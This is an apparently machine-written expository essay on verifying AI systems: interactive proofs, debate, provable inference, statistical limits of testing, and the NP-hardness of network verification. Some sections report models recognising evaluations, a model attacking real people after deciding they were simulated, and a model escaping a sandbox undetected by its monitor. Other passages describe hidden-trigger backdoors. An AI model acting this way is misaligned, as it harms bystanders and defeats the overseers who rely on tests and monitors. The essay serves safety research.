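Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. That team now prioritizes work likely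 to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than size. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less, and Anthropic wants monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Its researchers also investigate incidents in which a model misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real systems. They try to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. They can do this without explaining the rest of the network.

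## Checking a huge computation with an untrusted prover

With the methods so far, the examiner has to find a proof or run a program that searches for one. An interactive proof gives this work to a more powerful party, the prover, and protects the examiner even if the prover cheats. The examiner, also called the verifier, asks the prover random questions and accepts or rejects the claim based on the answers.

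An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one. The verifier can make this probability negligible, but because it isn't zero, the guarantee is slightly weaker than soundness in the earlier sense.

### The sumcheck protocol

Many interactive proofs rely on the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990 to prove the value of a very long sum. A small example uses f(x1, x2, x3) = x1·x2 + x3, where each variable is 0 or 1. The prover claims the values of f for all eight combinations add up to 6. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 at 101.

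1. The prover replaces x1 with a variable X, adds up f over the four combinations of x2 and x3, and sends the result, 2X + 2. The verifier checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed sum: 2 + 4 = 6. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates 2·5 + 2 = 12. The prover must now show that the remaining sum, with x1 = 5, is 12.
2. The prover sends 10X + 1, which is the sum over x3 with x1 = 5 and x2 = X. The verifier checks that 1 + 11 = 12, picks 7, and gets 71.
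3. The prover sends 35 + X. The verifier checks that 35 + 36 = 71, picks 9, and gets 44.

Finally, the verifier itself calculates f(5, 7, 9) = 5·7 + 9 = 44. The numbers match, so it accepts. It has evaluated f only once, at a point not among the eight combinations in the sum.

Suppose the prover had instead claimed that the sum was 7. It could not send 2X + 2, because 2 + 4 is not 7, so it would have to send a different line, such as 3X + 2. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these meet only at X = 0. When the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 17 instead of 12, so the prover has another false claim to defend. It might continue with 15X + 1 and then 2 + X, which pass the checks in rounds 2 and 3. But the last line gives 11 at X = 9, while f(5, 7, 9) is 44, so the verifier rejects.

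The prover escapes detection only if one of the random numbers is a point where a false line crosses the true one. The chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round, so over three rounds it is at most 3/101, or about 3 percent.

For n variables, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) bounds the chance of error by μn/p, where p is the modulus and μ is the highest degree of the polynomials the prover sends (1 in the example). The sum has 2^n terms, but the protocol has only n rounds, so 100 variables give about 10^30 terms and 100 rounds. With 100 variables, μ = 1, and p of about 2^61, a false claim passes at most about once in 2 × 10^16 attempts.

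Sumcheck can also prove that a specification holds. If the specification is a logical formula of manageable size, multiplication can represent "and", and 1 − v can represent "not v". This gives a polynomial that equals 1 on every input that breaks the specification and 0 on every other input, so its sum is the number of counterexamples. By showing that the sum is 0, a prover shows that none of the 2^n inputs is a counterexample. The modulus has to be larger than the number of inputs, because otherwise the sum could be 0 even when counterexamples exist, as it would be with 101 counterexamples modulo 101.

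*zkLLMPoT* points out that sumcheck only reduces a claim to a smaller one, so the verifier still has to evaluate the polynomial at the final random point or get a proof of its value there. The prover's work can also be enormous, since in general it has to add up all 2^n terms.

### What a weak verifier can check

Adi Shamir extended these ideas to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check in polynomial time by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins a board game on an n-by-n board under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves to a polynomial in n. A prover that had solved such a game could convince a verifier that White wins, even though the verifier could never explore all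 the possible games itself.

The theorem shows that an overseer can check a system far more capable than itself without trusting it. But it applies only to claims with a precise mathematical form, so specifying what counts as harm remains difficult. It also assumes a prover that can do unlimited work, which no real AI system can.

Many questions about AI systems also depend on human judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) model a human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. Sumcheck doesn't work with such a box, because it ends by evaluating a polynomial at a point like (5, 7, 9). A person can say whether a contract clause is fair, but not what their verdict would be if some yes-or-no fact about the clause had the value 5. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, meaning the equality can fail when the computation consults an oracle.

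### Debate between two provers

A second prover removes this obstacle. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI models defend opposing answers and a human decides which answer is right. They proved that debate can also settle every problem in PSPACE, and their result relativizes.

Suppose one debater claims that a computation of a million steps ends in "yes". It writes down what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The opponent says which half contains an error, and the first debater writes down the memory's contents halfway through that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If that step is a question for a human, the judge answers it. A computation of 2^100 steps would take 100 rounds.

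The judge may have to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect, leaving out the debaters' own work. Nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time needs more than about log n + 6 bits for an input of n bits, which is 26 bits for a million-bit input. Such a proof would improve on the best known lower bounds on circuit size.

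### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The honest debater wins the million-step debate only if it can tell which half contains the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

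Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one half of this claim is false, but would have to learn something about the factors to say which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and an honest debater that guessed every time would find the smaller factor about once in 10^308 debates.

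A judge might reject this argument because the proof that the test works is much easier to check than a search for factors. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to dismiss, since an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains a mistake, and nearly every step the judge examines is correct.

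Random checks help only when a wrong argument must contain many errors. If 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong, checking 20 at random finds an error 88 percent of the time. If only one step is wrong, checking 20 finds it 2 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may work for arguments too large for an unaided person to follow, but only if the arguments are robust to a few errors or small relative to the computation used in training. They think many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

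### Three ways around the problem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater can always win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, so the honest one can search it for the mistake. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. An AI system might be able to give the right answer but not to write out such a long argument.

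*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), keeps the argument short by changing what the opponent has to do. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

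Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Her reward is proportional to the error, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

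This protects Bob but makes it harder for Alice to win when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims only slightly affect the conclusion. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and each of the 400 has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. Overturning the majority would take at least 100 errors. The expected number is 4, so the chance of 100 or more is at most 4 percent, even if the errors tend to occur together. But if a proof needs all 400 of its steps and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, its chance of failing could be as high as 100 percent.

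The protocol rejects correct arguments that are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, but it excludes arguments like long mathematical proofs unless someone can find a stable version. Bob may also have to do a lot of work. The bound they prove on that work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is about 10^9. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.

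Chen and colleagues return to a single prover, because debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation with an oracle, since the result may depend on every answer and the verifier may then have to check them all. Their protocols work when the result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, if a result rests on 10,000 human judgements and can change only when more than 1 percent of them are wrong, a cheating prover would have to falsify more than 100. Checking 500 at random would catch it more than 99 percent of the time.

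Chen and colleagues think this assumption is natural, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single judgement isn't worth much. But the assumption excludes some of the cases that matter most for safety. One of their examples is an AI-written legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If a single bad clause makes the contract harmful, checking 500 of 10,000 passages at random would miss it 95 percent of the time.

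### Judges who make mistakes

Human error is a particular problem for debate because the result can depend on one small question at the end. A judge who is wrong about 1 percent of questions could be wrong much more often if a skilled debater steers the debate towards those questions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that a small number of wrong judgements can lead to a large error in what a model learns. It also finds cases in which debate is not the best way to learn from a judge. Earlier theory largely ignored whether debate is the best way to learn because it analysed the game and not the training.

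Experiments on debate have given mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports the finding in its title for problems with checkable answers. It notes that in earlier experiments, debate could beat consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer, when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

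In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the effect of debate depended on the judge. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, though the drop (p = 0.068) could more easily be due to chance than the gain. If weaker judges benefit less, this is a serious problem, because debate is meant to let a weak judge supervise stronger systems.

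*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who follow the rules and argue honestly may still disclose information they shouldn't.

### Proving that a model was run correctly

Interactive proofs can already show that a particular large language model produced a particular output. Someone who uses a model over the internet can't normally tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper one. With provable inference, the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it.

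*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this with the sumcheck protocol, which suits neural networks because most of their computation is adding up products of weights and inputs. To avoid a live exchange with the verifier, the prover computes each "random" challenge by hashing its own earlier messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later. The prover can't predict the hash before fixing those messages, so it can't tailor them to the challenge. The chance of a false proof passing is about 2^−103, or 1 in 10^31.

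Anthropic released a similar system, FlashProve, in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor. The two new systems compare as follows:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
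| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens per proof | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Cost of proving, relative to running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The overhead ratios are only roughly comparable because each team measured against a different way of running the model. The proofs also differ in coverage. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the model's most likely next token after the given text, while a Sable proof covers every token of the reply.

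The proofs require exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matches the original's most likely next token at only 86.3 percent of positions in a test text. A provider has to serve this version because the proof doesn't cover the original.

FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that their protocol is sound. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

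A proof of correct inference does not show that the model behaves well. If a model had learned Arvan's second function, which tells the truth until a certain date and lies afterwards, its lies would come with proofs as valid as those for its true answers. *zkLLMPoT* extends such proofs to training, but correctly executed training can still produce a model that lies.

Provable inference can still make other evidence more useful. An outside evaluator could confirm that the model it tested is the one the public is using, and regulators could check that a company runs only approved models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The conclusions would still depend on the quality of the tests or the approval process.

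If someone had proved that a network with a given fingerprint meets a specification on every input, a proof of inference would extend that guarantee to the replies users receive. But proving that the network meets the specification is much harder than proving inference. The provider has already done the computation behind a single reply, so proving it correct takes less than a hundred times as much computation as running the model. Applying sumcheck directly to every possible input would mean adding up an astronomical number of terms. Someone first has to find a shorter proof, for example by bound propagation. The prover can then use cryptography to show that this proof is valid without revealing the weights, as Zhong and colleagues did with CROWN.

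## What testing alone can never establish

When nobody has a proof about a network, the evidence is usually a record of black-box tests. Two short calculations show how much these tests can establish, and only one depends on the number of possible inputs.

### One bad input

Suppose exactly one of a system's N possible inputs makes it fail, and each input is equally likely to be that one. An examiner who tries q inputs finds the failing one with probability at most q/N. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because until the examiner finds the failing input, each result rules out only the input tried.

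A 64-bit adder has 2^128 input pairs. If someone secretly altered it to give one wrong sum, a trillion tests would find the error with probability 10^12/2^128, or about 3 × 10^−27. This limit on testing doesn't apply to a SAT solver that compares the altered circuit with a ripple-carry adder, because the solver analyzes the circuit's wiring.

Faults that affect many inputs are much easier to find. If one input in a million causes a failure, five million random tests will find an example more than 99 percent of the time, however large N is.

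### Failure rates

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and testers draw inputs independently at random from that same distribution. The system passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small and falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is at most about 3/n, because a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time.

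N does not appear in this formula, so 3,000 clean tests support a limit of one failure in 1,000 whether the system has a million possible inputs or 10^94. Testing can therefore measure ordinary reliability even when the input space is huge. Ruling out very low failure rates is much harder. Showing that the rate is below 10^−9 takes about 3 billion clean tests, and a single failure in that many tests would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

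Even a failure rate of 10^−9 may be too high for a popular chatbot. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, so this rate would mean at least one failure on a typical day.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that must have at most a 10^−9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure rate per input has to be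 below about 2.8 × 10^−15.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of reducing the number of tests. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

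The other is to run separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in 10^10. About 300,000 tests without a failure would support the one-in-100,000 rate for each program. But programmers may make the same mistakes, so the failures may not be independent, and confirming directly that joint failures are so rare would take about 3 × 10^10 tests.

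Slow systems are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Testers can also run many copies of a chatbot at once, but someone or something has to judge each answer, and judging an answer may take longer than producing it.

### Agarwal's impossibility theorem

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026), an independent researcher, argues that no procedure, including testing, can certify an AI system as aligned over an open-ended range of inputs. In particular, Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where "tractable" means that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

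One of the paper's two theorems rests on NP-hardness and undecidability, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites it in arguing that alignment is unsolvable. The other theorem, which concerns evidence, holds that a sound and tractable verifier must reject some aligned systems because it can query only finitely many inputs.

Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. The system takes a number x from the same range and returns 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, meaning it returns 1 on at least 95 percent of inputs. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two values, so an examiner who tests no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

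To get a general bound, Agarwal notes that n queries divide the range into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. Suppose the border between aligned and misaligned values of θ lies in the middle of that gap. Every system with θ inside the gap gives the same answers to all n queries, and some of these systems are misaligned, so a sound verifier can't approve any of them. It therefore wrongly rejects the aligned half of the gap, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the border at 0.05, the verifier rejects every aligned system with θ above 0.

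The bound holds for a verifier that only queries, fixes its queries in advance, and doesn't know where the border is. A verifier that chooses each query after seeing the previous answer can halve the range with each query, so nine queries locate θ to within 1/512. A verifier that knows the border needs only one query, at x = 0.05. An output of 1 means θ is below 0.05, and an output of 0 means it is 0.05 or more, so the verifier wrongly rejects only the system with θ exactly 0.05.

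These shortcuts exist because the examiner knows the system has a single threshold. They wouldn't help anyone find one bad input among 2^128, so Agarwal's point about testing holds for systems in general.

The proof assumes that the verdict depends only on the answers to queries, so its conclusion does not hold for a verifier that reads the parameter θ. Such a verifier makes no queries. It compares θ with 0.05 once and always gives the right verdict, so it is sound, complete and tractable for this example. Agarwal's definitions nevertheless allow it, because they give the verifier the system itself and measure its running time against the size of θ.

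The same assumption undermines Agarwal's claim that this barrier would remain even if P = NP, that is, even if every NP-complete problem had a fast solution. In that case, a fast program could determine from a ReLU network's weights whether the network meets the kind of specification that Katz and colleagues studied, without sampling any inputs.

Agarwal's experiment also used interval propagation, a verification method that does not sample. The network had two inputs and one hidden layer of 32 neurons, and it was meant to return at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval propagation proved this for boxes covering up to 49 percent of that region but not for larger ones. For the whole region, it guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002.

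Agarwal treats this failure as the gap that the theorem predicts, but the theorem is about sampling. The larger boxes may have failed only because interval bounds are loose. The specification may also be false somewhere, since the network reached only 95 percent accuracy on a grid of points. A complete verifier could check whether it is, because a network of this shape has at most 529 activation regions.

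Agarwal accepts that sound and tractable checks are possible over bounded sets of inputs, and that sound and complete verification is practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers, although it can take exponential time in the worst case. These are major concessions because deployed networks, including LLMs, have bounded inputs, and even the threshold example has a bounded range.

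The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim specify what it guarantees, for which inputs, and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure came from an internal set of test prompts and gives no bound for other prompts. Agarwal also warns that making sure a verified region matches the inputs a system will receive in use can be harder than the verification.

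### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Recording only whether a system passed a test discards useful information. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt in one run and give a dangerous answer in another. Jones and colleagues therefore measure a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. They can calculate the chance of one specific answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, even if that answer would appear only once in a billion runs.

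The highest elicitation probability, which is the worst prompt's chance of producing a failure, grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 10 prompts has a probability of 10^−8, the worst of 100 has 10^−4, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−2. The exponent halves each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 0.1, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.3. Yet testers who tried the first 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen no failure.

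The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, the highest score should often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

One forecasting method was tested on prompts designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most effective prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000.

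Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

The experiments never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and both sets of prompts came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts in response to what works. A hidden trigger would make the forecasts even less reliable. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret 128-bit password, the scores for all other prompts may show no sign of it, and anyone relying on the fitted line would then wrongly conclude that the model is safe. The bound of q/N still applies here.

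Other researchers try to estimate low probabilities from the numbers inside a model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how often a transformer will rank a particular token as the most likely next one, given a precisely defined distribution of prompts. If that probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no example, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

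One approach is to extrapolate from internal values. Suppose that, over 10,000 prompts, the token's score falls short of the winning score by an average of six standard deviations, and that the shortfall follows a bell curve. The token should then win about once in a billion prompts, although it never won in the sample. But the shortfall may not follow a bell curve so far from its average, and a small departure there can make the estimate wrong by orders of magnitude.

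With importance sampling, testers instead look for prompts that make the rare output more likely, test many of them, and correct for having chosen them deliberately. Suppose a model fails half the time when a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. Testers who put the word in every prompt would soon measure the 50 percent rate, and multiplying it by one in a million gives an estimated failure rate of 5 × 10^−7. If they overlooked another word that caused failures, their estimate would be too low. In the 2024 paper's experiments on small transformers, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

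*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, an event with a probability of 10^−8 could be divided into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Testers first find prompts that reach a modest score for the target token, then estimate how many prompts of that kind reach a higher score, and so on. This works only if the score rises gradually towards the failure, which may not happen with a password-like trigger. Both papers also study single tokens, whereas harmful behaviour can take many forms.

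### Tests that a model can recognise

The limit of 3/n holds only for inputs drawn from the same mix as the tests. Suppose a chatbot always fails in Portuguese, which makes up 5 percent of its real use. A billion tests in English would never reveal this, but 300 prompts drawn at random from real use would include about 15 in Portuguese, all of which would fail.

This problem takes a special form in AI models, which may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. In December 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one such test, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The site also reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had written in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

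A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is, or acting on that conclusion. But suppose a model recognised 96 percent of its tests and always behaved well in those. Only 120 million of 3 billion clean tests would then be evidence about its behaviour when it does not suspect a test. The limit on its failure rate in those cases would rise from 10^−9 to 2.5 × 10^−8, assuming the unrecognised tests were typical of real use. If it recognised every test, as in Arvan's argument, no number of tests would provide this evidence.

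Researchers know less about how often recognition changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, which use interpretability tools to look for signs of recognition inside the model. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36 percent of those for the earlier Opus 5.5, the signs were strong enough for a judge to connect them to a specific choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

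Believing that it is in a test does not always make a model behave better. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

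Developers can avoid unrepresentative tests by monitoring a model in real use, though a failure may do harm before anyone notices it, and the monitor may miss some failures entirely. If it catches each failure independently with probability d, then n uses without an alarm support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. Missing half of all failures therefore only doubles the limit, but a monitor that misses nearly all failures of a certain kind provides almost no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

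*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In one experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused in 64 percent of runs. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

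## Worst-case hardness and what follows from it

An examiner who can read a network's weights isn't bound by the limits on sampling, but verification is still computationally hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network, so a fast way to verify every network would also be a fast way to solve every such puzzle.

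### Turning a formula into a network

The puzzle is called 3-SAT. It starts with a formula made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three parts by "or", and each part is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether some choice of 0s and 1s for the variables makes the whole formula true, as in this example:

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3)

Setting x1 to 1 and the other two to 0 satisfies this formula. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Working with clauses loses nothing important because, as *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) notes, a standard procedure converts any Boolean formula into clauses that are satisfiable exactly when the original is, and the length grows only in proportion to the original's.

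*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives a translation that needs only one hidden layer. The network for the formula above has eight hidden neurons and three inputs, each between 0 and 1.

Two of the neurons represent the clauses. The first computes max(0, 1 − x1 − x2 − x3). When the inputs are 0s and 1s, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For a negated variable, the construction uses 1 − x instead of x, so the second neuron computes max(0, x1 + x2 − x3 − 1).

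The clause neurons are not enough, because the inputs can be fractions. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of any clause add up to 1.5 and every clause neuron returns 0, so even an unsatisfiable formula would look satisfiable.

The other six neurons, two for each input x, prevent this. Each pair computes max(0, 0.5 − x) and max(0, x − 0.5), which add up to the distance between x and 0.5. This distance is 0.5 when x is 0 or 1, and smaller for anything in between.

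The output y is the sum of these six neurons minus the two clause neurons. It can reach 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1 and both clauses are true:

| x1, x2, x3 | Sum of the six neurons | Clause neurons | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

If the specification is that y stays below 1.5, every counterexample is a satisfying assignment, and the specification holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has 2n + m hidden neurons and the critical output is n/2. A computer can construct this network quickly, even for a large formula.

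The original proof by Katz and colleagues had a flaw in the test meant to force inputs to 0 or 1. The test accepted an input x if max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) was at most a small number ε. But if ε is 0.1 and x is 0.5, both terms are 0, so the test accepts 0.5. Sälzer and Lange, who never doubted the theorem, repaired the proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses another repair, which requires x to equal max(0, 2x − 1), an equation that only 0 and 1 satisfy.

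Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains as hard even when the network has only one hidden layer and one output. They proved the same for networks in which each weight and bias has one of three values: 0, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number.

### Finding a counterexample and proving there is none

P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems, including 3-SAT, are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

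In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) use the activation pattern, rather than the counterexample itself, as evidence that a counterexample exists. Network inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues did not show that there is always a counterexample short enough to write down. With the activation pattern fixed, the network is linear, so the search for a violation is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

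This argument also shows that the hardness comes from the neurons' on-off choices and not from the number of possible inputs. A network with k ReLU neurons has at most 2^k activation patterns, so a verifier can settle any question of this kind with at most 2^k linear programs. If k is ten, that is 1,024 linear programs, even if the network has a million inputs. With a fixed limit on the number of ReLU neurons, the problem is in P.

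The opposite question, whether the specification holds for every input, is coNP-complete. A "no" answer has short evidence, but a "yes" answer may not. If every true specification had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. So there are probably networks that meet their specification but have no short proof of this in any format, and even an extremely capable AI could not write one. The AI might still convince an examiner through an interactive proof, but this might require an enormous computation.

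### What the theorem rules out

Unless P = NP, no verifier can be both sound and complete and run in polynomial time on every ReLU network. A single CROWN pass is incomplete, branch and bound is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time, and sampling is unsound.

Agarwal derives the same conclusion from the work of Katz and colleagues, but adds that verifying a network over its whole input domain requires reasoning about all its activation regions. That claim restates premise 3 of the argument from size. The NP-completeness result doesn't depend on it, and branch and bound often settles huge numbers of activation patterns at once.

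The theorem describes how the running time must grow across an infinite family of networks, including the hardest ones to verify. It doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. For a single network and specification, the correct answer is either "holds" or "fails", and one of two trivial programs prints it immediately. Complexity theory therefore sets no minimum time for an individual case.

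The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly the running time grows. It is compatible with exponential running times as different as 2^n and 2^(n/100) steps for n neurons. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, these come to about 2 × 10^90 steps and eight steps, respectively.

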